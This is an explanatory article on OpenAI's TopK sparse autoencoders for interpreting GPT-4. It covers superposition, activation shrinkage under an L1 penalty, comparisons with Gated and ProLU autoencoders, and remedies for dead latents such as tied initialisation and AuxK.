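# OpenAI's 16-million-latent TopK sparse autoencoder for GPT-4

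## Sparse autoencoders and the problem OpenAI set out to solve

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It takes the long list of numbers that a language model computes at each word and rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set, called a dictionary. Researchers hope these patterns are easier to interpret than the raw numbers, which mean little to people. One pattern might appear with legal citations, for example, and another with closing quotation marks.

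On 6 June 2024 OpenAI published a dictionary of 16 million patterns for its language model GPT-4. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) claimed that a simpler way of enforcing sparsity and two changes to the training make dictionaries of this size practical. They also claimed that the dictionaries' error falls smoothly as they grow, and that larger ones are generally better on several measures of quality.

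### Activations and the residual stream

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token position a transformer, the usual architecture for such models, carries a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write its value after layer ℓ as

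h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

Here h_0 is the vector representing the input token, Attn is the output of a layer's attention step, which moves information between positions, and MLP is the output of a step that works on each position separately. Each layer only adds to the vector, so late in the network it is the sum of h_0 and the outputs of all earlier layers. Its value on a given token is an activation vector. This has 768 entries in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that Gao and colleagues used for many of their experiments.

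The researchers took their vectors from the residual stream about three quarters of the way through GPT-2 small and five sixths of the way through GPT-4. They expected the stream at those points to hold many features without yet being specialized for predicting the next token. They used text sequences of only 64 tokens, which they acknowledged may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

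Interpretability researchers have had some success reading activation vectors one number at a time, where each number is the activation of a neuron, an individual unit inside a layer. Some neurons in image classifiers, for example, respond to curves and little else. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a typical example, a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

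There is even less reason to expect single coordinates to mean anything in the residual stream. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, which gives individual units some special status, but nothing comparable happens in the stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes this point with a thought experiment about word vectors, which it extends to the residual stream. Multiplying every vector by an invertible matrix, and building the inverse into the weights that read it, changes every coordinate but not the model's output. Any meaning the vector has must therefore lie along directions that somebody has to find.

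### Superposition

A 768-dimensional space can hold at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model presumably represents far more than 768 features. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model fits them in by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular, which causes some interference between features.

Elhage and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, showed this happening in a small network. It compressed five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions, then recovered them through a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. When the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in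 each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart. If one feature is present at strength 1, measuring along a neighbour's direction gives a false reading of 0.31, and measuring along either of the two far directions gives −0.81, which the ReLU removes. This much interference is tolerable. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, both at strength 1, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse enough that such coincidences are rare. Interference is much easier to avoid in higher dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially with its dimension.

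None of this proves that GPT-4 works the same way. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would generalise from their toy networks to real ones, and four years later Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. They cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise even though the network has enough neurons to give each feature its own, so polysemantic neurons alone don't establish superposition. They also note that dictionary methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, which makes a successful dictionary weaker evidence for the hypothesis than it seems. The assumption that features are linear directions also has counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that holds in some settings.

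### The baseline autoencoder

Suppose the hypothesis is roughly right, and each activation vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set. The autoencoder's job is to learn the set from examples. The version that Gao and colleagues took as their baseline comes from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who published it in 2023. For an activation vector x with d entries it computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

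x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. It subtracts a learned offset, b_pre, from the input and takes the dot product of the result with each of the n rows of the matrix W_enc. Each dot product is large when the two vectors point the same way. The encoder then adds b_enc, and the ReLU turns negative values into zero. The output, z, is a list of n values, most of which should be zero. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each non-zero value in z by the matching column of W_dec, sums the results, and adds b_pre back to produce the reconstruction x̂.

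Each of the n hidden units, called latents, has an encoder direction that determines when it activates and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction when it does. There are usually many more latents than entries in x. One of Gao and colleagues' comparisons on GPT-2 small used 32,768 latents for 768-dimensional vectors, or about 43 per dimension.

Training adjusts all the weights to minimise the loss

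L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty equal to a constant λ, which the experimenter picks, times the L1 norm of z (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). Without the penalty, nothing in the loss would favour using few latents. With a very large λ, every latent would stay at zero and the reconstruction would be b_pre whatever the input. Between these extremes, activating a latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the reconstruction error by more than it adds to the penalty. For a single latent whose decoder direction has length 1, this requires the input to extend more than λ/2 along that direction.

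Penalising the number of active latents directly would be more natural, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number changes in jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient descent no signal. The baseline instead penalises the L1 norm, which has a useful slope. However, halving every value in z and doubling the length of every decoder column halves this penalty without changing the reconstruction or the number of active latents. Experimenters prevent this by holding the decoder columns at length 1.

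Three quantities used throughout the literature describe the result. The size of the dictionary is n. L0 is the number of latents with non-zero values on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. Normalised MSE (mean squared error) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the average activation vector, so it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that does no better than the average. Gao and colleagues computed it after centring each vector and scaling it to length 1, so that unusually long vectors would not dominate the figure.

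### Latents and features

A latent is a countable component of the autoencoder, while a feature is a property that the language model itself is supposed to represent. No one has a list of those features. OpenAI's public announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), calls the 16 million latents "features" and describes them as "patterns of activity that we hope are human interpretable". Because this is only a hope, the two terms are best kept separate.

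Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, made the same distinction in their notation. They assumed that a set of unknown "network features" generates the activations, and aimed to learn a dictionary with a close match for each one. They found a latent that activates almost only on apostrophes. Removing its contribution mainly lowered the probability the model gave to a following "s", as one would want from an apostrophe feature. But it did not activate on the apostrophes in "I'll" and "don't", which other latents covered. The dictionary alone does not show whether the model has one apostrophe feature that the dictionary split up, or several features that share a punctuation mark.

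There is also no agreed definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would qualify. It could be any property that humans understand, but a model that predicts protein structures might have found a real regularity in chemistry that nobody has a word for yet. They leaned towards the third definition, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. Barez and colleagues also require that the structure predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on the model's behaviour. A latent can fail any of these tests and still help to lower the reconstruction error.

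### From image patches to GPT-4

In 1993, Mallat and Zhang represented signals sparsely, as sums of a few elements from an oversized dictionary. Olshausen and Field learned such a dictionary from natural images in 1996. These methods are slow because they solve a separate optimisation problem for every input. A sparse autoencoder instead computes the coefficients in one pass through its encoder.

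Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, removed the penalty as well. Their network keeps the k largest hidden values for each input and sets the rest to zero. They tested it on handwritten digits and photographs of toys, where its codes gave better classification than several other methods. They also noticed that some hidden units went unused when k was small.

Work on language models followed a decade later. Cunningham and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, whose vectors have 512 and 1,024 entries. Their main comparison used a dictionary only twice as wide as the activations. They scored latents automatically, by having a language model describe each one and testing how well the description predicted when the latent activated. The learned directions scored higher than the raw coordinates,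 random directions and two standard statistical decompositions. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last one, perhaps because the scoring works poorly for latents whose meaning lies in their effect on the output. The Anthropic work by Bricken and colleagues appeared the same autumn.

Anthropic then moved to a commercial model, publishing dictionaries with millions of latents for Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024. OpenAI's release followed about two weeks later. In *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a note posted that day, the developer Simon Willison called it a similar result and found it odd that the author list included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had both left OpenAI within the past month. The two had led the Superalignment team, OpenAI's group for controlling future AI systems more capable than people, and that team's interpretability researchers did the work.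 Along with the paper, OpenAI released code, a set of dictionaries for GPT-2 small and a website for browsing latents. A peer-reviewed version, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), appeared under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

### What stood in the way of larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues wanted a large autoencoder because GPT-4 has such broad abilities that they thought a faithful account of its internal state would need a very large number of sparse features. They named three obstacles.

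The deepest problem is that the training loss does not measure what researchers want from a dictionary. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with an autoencoder that has infinitely many latents, one for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct everything perfectly with a single active latent per token, so its error and L0 would both be as good as possible, but it would be a lookup table that explains nothing. Real dictionaries are nowhere near that limit, but the example shows that better error and sparsity scores don't prove that the latents are better. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reach the same view in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They argue that four properties need separate tests: recovering the model's real structure, having a meaning people can state, reflecting the computation the model performs, and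 being useful for a task. Gao and colleagues responded to the problem with four quality metrics of their own.

Making a dictionary larger also causes more latents to stop activating during training. These dead latents use computation but contribute nothing. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

The L1 penalty also requires choosing λ. A large value gives few active latents and a poor reconstruction, and a small value does the reverse. Nobody can tell beforehand which λ will produce a given L0, so experimenters have to search. For the baseline on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues tried five values of λ across a tenfold range, along with four learning rates, and trained for eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens. Such a search is practical on a small model but much less so at 16 million latents. Being unable to set L0 directly also makes autoencoders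 harder to compare, since two that differ in both error and L0 have no obvious ranking. And because the L1 penalty grows with the size of each value, it lowers the values of latents that ought to be active, which is called activation shrinkage. Makhzani and Frey's rule has no λ to search for, because the experimenter chooses the number of active latents before training starts.

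## The TopK activation function

TopK is Makhzani and Frey's rule applied to the activations of a language model. At the suggestion of their co-author Gabriel Goh, Gao and colleagues put it in place of the baseline's ReLU, so that the encoder becomes

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The matrix product gives n numbers, one for each latent. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. The decoder is the same as in the baseline, but the main training loss is now just the squared reconstruction error:

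L = ‖x − x̂‖²

TopK removes the need for the L1 penalty and its coefficient λ. The full training recipe adds a small second loss to keep latents from dying, but nothing in the recipe penalises latents for being active.

### Five latents with k = 2

Suppose a dictionary has only five latents and k is 2. The table gives invented encoder outputs for two tokens, before and after TopK.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
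|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A, before TopK | 0.3 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Token A, after TopK | 0 | 2.1 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Token B, before TopK | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Token B, after TopK | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

On token A, the reconstruction is 2.1 times the decoder direction of latent 2, plus 1.7 times that of latent 4, plus b_pre. On token B, it uses latents 1 and 3 instead. A ReLU with no bias would have kept every latent with a positive value, four on token A and three on token B.

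The cutoff differs from token to token. It lies between 0.9 and 1.7 on token A and between 0.1 and 0.2 on token B, so latent 5 is off at 0.9 on token A, while latent 3 is on at 0.2 on token B. A latent in a TopK encoder can therefore be zero even when its pattern is present, because k other latents had higher values.

The equation for z also omits b_enc, the bias that the baseline adds before its ReLU to give each latent its own threshold. Gao and colleagues trained TopK autoencoders with and without this bias and found no difference in the final error. Training converged slightly more slowly without it, but they suspected the encoder's learning rate might be responsible and did not investigate further.

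If fewer than k encoder outputs were positive, TopK alone would keep a negative one. OpenAI's code prevents this by also applying a ReLU. For reasonable choices of k, however, the k largest outputs are almost always positive, and the training curves with and without the ReLU are indistinguishable.

Removing the penalty also makes it optional to hold the decoder columns at length 1, because training can no longer lower the loss by shrinking the latent values and lengthening the columns to match. The researchers kept the constraint because it still lowered the error slightly.

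TopK is easy to train by gradient descent. Small changes in the kept values pass straight through to the decoder, and small changes in the discarded values have no effect, so the gradient is exact except at ties. However, a latent that never ranks among the top k gets no gradient from the main loss and cannot improve. This is one way latents die, and TopK alone does not prevent it.

### Activation shrinkage

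The L1 penalty makes active latents too small even when the autoencoder could reconstruct its input perfectly. Take a dictionary with one latent, whose decoder direction has length 1, and an input that extends a distance a along that direction. If the latent's value is z, the baseline loss is

(a − z)² + λz

The derivative of the loss (a − z)² + λz with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero when z = a − λ/2. For a = 3 and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at z = 2.5, where the error adds 0.25 and the penalty adds 2.5, for a total of 2.75. At the correct value, z = 3, the error is zero but the penalty is 3. Training therefore moves the latent away from the correct value, and more data or a better optimiser won't help. Without the penalty, the minimum is at z = 3.

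The shortfall is λ/2 however strong the input is, so weak inputs lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, an input of 3 loses a sixth of its value, an input of 1 loses half, and an input of 0.5 or less becomes zero. *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives the same effect with a shortfall of cd/2, where c is the penalty coefficient and d is the dimension of the activation. Averaging the squared error over the vector's entries, instead of summing it, produces the extra factor of d.

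Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, measured shrinkage in real dictionaries. They calculated the number γ by which all the reconstructions should be divided to minimize their average error. γ is 1 when there is no shrinkage and below 1 when the reconstructions are systematically too small. For ReLU autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 and fell further as λ rose, so the sparsest dictionaries had the most shrinkage. The same pattern held on Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. Comparing the lengths of inputs and reconstructions would have overstated the shrinkage, because imperfect reconstructions leave something out and so have a smaller mean squared length than the inputs even when there is no shrinkage.

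The L1 norm is also a poor measure of the number of active latents. It is the same for one latent with a value of 3 as for three latents with the same direction and a value of 1 each, although L0 is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. Under TopK, the three latents would take up three of the k places.

### How much of the gap shrinkage explains

TopK has no L1 penalty, so it should not shrink its latents' values. Gao and colleagues checked this with a procedure they call refinement. They ran the encoder on an activation vector, recorded which latents were active, and froze that set and the decoder. Then they searched for the non-negative values of those latents that minimised the reconstruction error. If the encoder's values had been too small, the search would tend to raise them, as it would raise 2.5 to 3 in the one-latent example.

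Refinement raised the values for ReLU autoencoders on average, as expected from shrinkage. It changed the values for TopK autoencoders less, with no bias in either direction.

But refinement noticeably lowered the reconstruction error for both kinds, so TopK's values are not optimal either. One likely reason is that an encoder computes each latent's value separately, while the best value depends on which other latents are active. Suppose two decoder directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.5, and the input is their sum. If the encoder directions are the same as the decoder directions, each latent gets a value of 1.5 instead of the correct 1, because it picks up half of the other's contribution. A trained encoder can learn different directions to reduce this double counting, but with many more latents than dimensions it cannot remove all of it. Refinement sets the values jointly, so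 it can correct such errors by lowering or raising values.

Even after refinement, ReLU autoencoders had a higher error than TopK autoencoders, so shrinkage accounts for only part of ReLU's disadvantage. Because refinement gives the active latents their best possible values, the remaining gap must come from the choice of latents or from the decoder directions.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They froze a trained ReLU autoencoder's encoder and decoder directions and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent, a correction related to Wright and Sharkey's earlier proposal to fine-tune a scaling factor per latent. This removed the shrinkage but gave only a small part of the improvement they got by training their own architecture from scratch. They inferred that most of the improvement came from better encoder and decoder directions. Their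 test used a one-layer model and OpenAI's used GPT-2 small, so neither shows how much each cause contributes to the gap on GPT-4. But both suggest that training with an L1 penalty harms the autoencoder in ways that rescaling the latents afterwards can't fix.

### Two rivals: Gated and ProLU

TopK was one of several attempts in the spring of 2024 to get around these problems. The architecture of Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, is called the Gated autoencoder. They observed that the baseline encoder has two functions: it determines which latents are active, and it estimates how strong they are. The L1 penalty is needed for the first and distorts the second. A Gated autoencoder therefore computes them separately:

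gate = 1 if W_gate(x − b_pre) + b_gate > 0, and 0 otherwise

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag(x − b_pre) + b_mag)

z = gate × magnitude

The two paths share their encoder directions. Each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate times a learned positive factor, so the second path adds very few parameters.

The gate compares a raw value with zero, and the L1 penalty applies only to the positive part of that value. The gate's output steps from 0 to 1, which gives no useful slope, so the reconstruction error alone can't train the gate. The researchers therefore add an auxiliary loss, the error of a second reconstruction made directly from the positive raw values with a frozen copy of the decoder.

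In the one-latent example with a = 3 and λ = 1, the gate's raw value depends on the same two loss terms as the baseline latent, so it settles at 2.5, which is above zero and turns the latent on. The magnitude depends only on the reconstruction error and settles at 3. Shrinkage still affects the gate's raw value, but the final reconstruction doesn't use that number. An input below λ/2 still leaves the gate shut.

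Gated autoencoders still require a search for λ, and running the decoder twice means each training step takes up to 50 per cent more compute. To compensate, Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ReLU baselines 50 per cent more latents. Even so, the Gated autoencoders had a better trade-off between sparsity and fidelity at every site the researchers tested in three language models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. At many sites they needed only half as many active latents for the same fidelity.

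It is less clear that the latents themselves were better. Raters judged 342 of them as interpretable, uninterpretable or "maybe", without knowing which architecture each came from. The Gated latents scored slightly higher, but the difference was not significant at the 5 per cent level (p = 0.06). The researchers concluded only that the two kinds were at least comparable.

ProLU is simpler. Taggart (2024), in *ProLU: A Nonlinearity for Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that a negative bias in a ReLU encoder does two things. It keeps the latent off when the input is weak, which is useful, but it also subtracts a constant when the input is strong. For an encoder output m and a bias b, ProLU gives

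m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

With a bias of −1, ReLU and ProLU both turn an encoder output of 0.8 into 0. ReLU turns an output of 3 into 2, while ProLU leaves it at 3 because it uses the bias only as a threshold. Konda, Memisevic and Krueger had published a very similar function in 2014, as one of them pointed out under Taggart's post. Taggart added a separate threshold for each latent and a way to learn it.

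The threshold can't be learned from the true gradient for b, which is zero because the size of an active latent no longer depends on b. Taggart tried two substitutes. ProLU-ReLU uses the gradient that b would have in an ordinary ReLU. ProLU-STE uses a straight-through estimator, a standard method that treats a step function as if it had a usable slope. Its gradient for b equals m whenever the latent is active, so the thresholds of strongly active latents change faster.

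Both variants improved on ReLU, but Taggart was not sure why. He kept the L1 penalty, so it remained a source of shrinkage. He suggested that the invented gradients, rather than the pure threshold, might explain the gain, because they might happen to point more towards a low L0 than the true gradients of the L1 loss. In a comment on the post, Jeff Wu, writing as wuthejeff, said that OpenAI had been working on very similar things but had taken a slightly different route. TopK needs no invented gradient because it has no threshold to learn.

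### The comparison on GPT-2 small

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU autoencoders on GPT-2 small. They first fixed the dictionary at 32,768 latents and plotted normalised MSE against L0. TopK had a lower error than ReLU and ProLU at the same sparsity, and about the same error as Gated. Then they fixed L0 at 128 and varied the number of latents. As the number increased, TopK's error fell faster than ReLU's, which widened its lead.

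Only TopK can set L0 to exactly 128. For the other activation functions, the researchers interpolated between autoencoders with L0 above and below 128. They could not do this for ProLU-STE, because its autoencoders all had an L0 below 25 however small the penalty was. Taggart had seen the same behaviour, so it was probably not a fault in OpenAI's version, but the comparison at 128 is not informative about ProLU-STE.

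How fair such a comparison is depends on how well the other methods were tuned. Besides the ReLU search already described, the researchers tried three learning rates for both Gated and ProLU autoencoders. They combined these with five values of λ from 0.001 to 0.02 for Gated, and with six values from 0.0005 to 0.02 and both kinds of gradient for ProLU. They trained the Gated and ProLU autoencoders for six passes over the data, and the ReLU autoencoders for eight.

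The researchers also reset the dead latents in these baselines four times during training. The baselines ended up with about as many dead latents as TopK or fewer, so dead latents don't explain TopK's lead. The searches are reasonable, though their grids are coarse. The TopK autoencoders also had OpenAI's own method for preventing dead latents, so the experiment compares whole training recipes, not just activation functions.

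OpenAI described TopK as "comparable to Gated" in the caption of the plot at 32,768 latents but credited it with "the best performance overall" in the main text, and kept both statements in the ICLR version. They are compatible because the overall assessment also includes the language model's prediction loss when the reconstruction replaces its activation, and TopK did better than Gated on that measure. On reconstruction error at this size, the result is closer to a tie. TopK's clearest advantage over Gated is that it achieves its results with a simpler encoder, no auxiliary reconstruction for a gate, and no search for λ.

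TopK's lead over ReLU is much better established, at least on GPT-2 small. The dictionaries trained on that model were far smaller than the one for GPT-4, and the researchers said they were less confident in their baseline runs on GPT-4 activations. It is a plausible extrapolation that TopK keeps its lead at 16 million latents. Before the large run, the researchers relied on extensive small-scale tests. Leo Gao later wrote online that TopK consistently beat every alternative they tried in those tests.

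### Changing k after training

TopK lets researchers set L0 in advance, but nobody knows which k gives the most interpretable latents. It would be useful to train one autoencoder and pick k later, but its latents would have to form a progressive code. The latents with the largest values would give a rough reconstruction, and each additional one would improve it, much as some image formats show a blurred picture that sharpens as more data arrives.

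Gao and colleagues trained the autoencoder with k active latents and then ran it with a different number, k′. The code is progressive below k, so using fewer latents gives a rougher but still reasonable reconstruction. The error keeps falling slightly above k, which Makhzani and Frey had also noticed. As k′ increases further, the error rises substantially, although the effect on the language model's predictions is milder. Gao and colleagues described this as a kind of overfitting to k.

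The example with five latents shows how extra latents can increase the error. Running the dictionary with k′ = 3 on token A would add latent 5 at 0.9. Adding a vector of length 0.9 lowers the squared error only if the existing error has a component greater than 0.45 in the same direction. This is not guaranteed, because the encoder computes its outputs from the whole input, not from what the first two latents leave unexplained. If latent 5 points in a similar direction to latent 2, it may have a high value even though latent 2 already accounts for that part of the input. In training with k = 2, TopK would have discarded that value on this token, so the loss would not have pushed it down. Gao noted that in the real autoencoders the value ranked just below the cutoff is almost always still well above zero. A large k′ therefore adds many sizeable contributions that were never used together in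 training.

ReLU autoencoders don't have this problem. Their loss is computed from a reconstruction that uses every latent with a positive value, so adding latents improves the reconstruction until all the positive ones are in use.

OpenAI's remedy, Multi-TopK, adds together the reconstruction errors for two values of k. One version uses

L(k) + L(4k)/8

where L(k) is the error with k active latents. With k = 32, the autoencoder reconstructs each vector once from its top 32 latents and once from its top 128, with the same encoder and decoder, and the second error counts for an eighth as much as the first. The latents ranked 33rd to 128th now affect the loss, so their values have to make sense alongside the others. This was enough to make the code progressive for every k′, including values well above 4k.

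An autoencoder trained to produce a progressive code has a slightly higher error at k itself than an ordinary TopK autoencoder. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao said that a progressive code would let people train one autoencoder and use it at any k, but that this was somewhat worse than training for the k they wanted. He advised training a separate autoencoder for each k.

### A fixed threshold instead of a fixed number

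After training, one can also replace TopK with a single threshold θ for all tokens. Each latent keeps its value if it is above θ and becomes zero otherwise. This function is called JumpReLU, and a TopK encoder without b_enc is equivalent to a JumpReLU whose threshold varies by token. With θ = 0.45, token A in the example would keep three latents and token B only one. The average is still two latents per token, but token A keeps more because its encoder outputs are larger.

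This flexibility did not lower the error in Gao and colleagues' tests. For autoencoders trained with ordinary TopK, a threshold and a fixed number of latents gave the same error at the same average L0, as long as that L0 was below the k used in training. Above that k, the threshold gave a higher error. With Multi-TopK, the two methods gave nearly identical errors throughout.

The researchers nevertheless thought that forcing every token to use exactly k latents was probably suboptimal. These tests don't show whether it is, because the autoencoders had learned their directions under a fixed or nearly fixed k. Later designs such as BatchTopK and trained JumpReLU autoencoders let the number of latents vary between tokens during training as well.

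Some ReLU autoencoders also did better when trained with a low λ and then pruned with TopK or a threshold than when trained with a higher λ to reach the same L0. A low λ causes less shrinkage, and pruning removes weak activations that raise L0 but add little to the reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had warned that such pruning might close some of the gap between their Gated autoencoders and the baseline. It might also close some of the gap between ReLU and TopK, without retraining the ReLU autoencoder.

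Gao and colleagues dropped the experiments on changing k, including Multi-TopK, from the ICLR version, but its contributions note still credits Tom Dupré la Tour with them.

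## Dead latents and training at 16 million latents

A latent that TopK always discards gets no gradient for its encoder or decoder direction. The decoder gradient is proportional to the latent's value, which is zero, and the encoder gradient would have to pass back through TopK, which blocks it. The latent can become active again only if something else changes, such as the values of the live latents or the shared offset b_pre.

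Larger dictionaries make the dead-latent problem worse because each token still activates only k latents. In a dictionary of n latents, the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. With k = 32, that is one token in 1,024 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents and one in about 65,000 for a dictionary of 2 million. Many latents fall well below the average. Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of activation frequency roughly follows a bell curve, and its peak moves towards rarer activation as n grows.

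OpenAI counts a latent as dead if it has not activated in the last 10 million tokens, a definition taken from Anthropic. When OpenAI did nothing to prevent it, up to 90 per cent of latents died, and the reconstruction error was substantially worse. In its 16-million-latent dictionary, only 7 per cent of latents were dead, a little over a million, compared with about 65 per cent in Anthropic's largest dictionary. The two companies used different language models and activation functions, so this difference does not measure the effect of OpenAI's remedies.

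### Tied initialisation

One remedy for dead latents changes only the starting weights, so it adds no computation during training. The researchers set each latent's decoder direction to a random vector of length 1 and point its encoder direction the same way, so W_enc starts as the transpose of W_dec, apart from a scaling factor. The two matrices can diverge during training, whereas Cunningham and colleagues kept theirs tied throughout. Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic described the same initialisation at about the same time.

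A small calculation suggests why this helps. Take an input of length 1 and a latent whose encoder gives it a value of 0.5. If the encoder and decoder share a direction of length 1, adding the latent lowers the squared error from 1 to 0.75. If the decoder instead has an independent random direction of length 1, that direction will usually be almost perpendicular to the input in a high-dimensional space, and adding the latent will raise the error to about 1.25. Gradient descent then lowers the latent's value, so the latent ranks lower and is more likely to die.

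Tied initialisation also substantially lowered the final error of a GPT-2 small dictionary with about 130,000 latents. The researchers scaled the encoder so that the first reconstructions had the same length as the inputs, but this made no difference with tied initialisation.

### AuxK

The other remedy, AuxK, is an extra loss that acts throughout training. After the main reconstruction, the autoencoder has an error e = x − x̂. AuxK takes the latents currently flagged as dead, keeps the k_aux of them with the largest encoder outputs (typically 512), and decodes those alone to get ê = W_dec z. The auxiliary loss measures how badly they reconstruct the error:

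L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

The total loss is L + αL_aux, with α typically 1/32.

Suppose latent 5 is dead in the earlier five-latent example. On token A its encoder output is 0.9, too low to make the top two. AuxK multiplies its decoder direction by 0.9 anyway and compares the result with the reconstruction error left by latents 2 and 4. The gradient turns latent 5 towards that error. If latent 5 later ranks among the top k on some token, it also receives a gradient from the main loss and is no longer flagged as dead.

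Training is not very sensitive to the settings of AuxK, the auxiliary loss. The researchers set k_aux to a power of two close to half the width of the activation vector. They rescale the auxiliary error separately for each token because the size of the error AuxK models changes during training. At large scale the auxiliary loss was very occasionally NaN (not a number), so they set it to zero on those steps to keep the run from collapsing. AuxK adds only about 10 per cent to the compute used in training, since it reuses encoder outputs already computed for the main reconstruction.

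The flagging rule makes it harder to represent very rare patterns. A latent for a pattern that occurs once in 50 million tokens would be flagged as dead most of the time, and AuxK would keep training it to reconstruct unrelated errors. Gao and colleagues describe one activation per 10 million tokens as in some sense the minimum frequency, although the small weight on the auxiliary loss may let rarer latents survive.

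The researchers tested the remedies on GPT-2 small with a 2-million-latent dictionary and k = 32. With either remedy or both, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell for the rest of training. The researchers attribute most of the reduction to using both together. They also noticed that lowering the learning rate reduced the number of dead latents, though they didn't test this systematically.

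### When AuxK fails

Later researchers have used the same recipe for dictionaries of ordinary size. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) trains a dictionary of 16,384 latents, about a thousandth the size of OpenAI's. It keeps the 10-million-token window and the auxiliary loss weight of 1/32, includes 256 dead latents in that loss, and reports at most 3 dead latents at any recorded checkpoint. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) adapts AuxK to transcoders, related networks that predict a layer's output instead of reconstructing its input.

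Results vary much more outside language models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on language, vision, protein and genomic models. They could avoid dead latents altogether on every language model they tried. But on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, 72 per cent of latents were dead with the same configuration that left almost none dead on GPT-2.

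They traced the difference to entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent's starting encoder weight on that entry can then determine whether the latent is positive on every token or on none. If the weight is −0.01, the entry contributes −10 on every token, and the other entries are too small to bring the total above zero. With a weight of +0.01, the contribution is +10 and the total is always positive.

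Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the problem by γ, the length of the mean activation vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. They derive the share of latents that start out permanently negative as

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and C is about 4.26 for a test on 100,000 inputs. At γ = 1 the share is around one in 100,000. At γ = 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3, it is 39 per cent. More latents die because they are positive but always rank below the same k winners. At very high γ only those k survive, which with k = 64 and 8,192 latents leaves 99.2 per cent dead. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share that started out permanently negative and 0.89 with the share that TopK shut out.

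AuxK does little for the permanently negative latents because it applies a ReLU before decoding, so they add nothing to ê and get no gradient. They recover only as b_pre moves towards the mean activation, which is slow when the mean is large. At γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 per cent of latents were still dead after 2 million training steps without AuxK, and adding it brought diminishing benefit. Where AuxK did help, it mostly kept latents that were outranked but still positive from becoming negative as the live latents adjusted.

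*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) replaces the ReLU inside AuxK with a leaky ReLU, which passes negative values through at reduced strength. In a synthetic test, this restored a gradient to latents that had none. The test shows that training can update such latents again, but not that they become useful.

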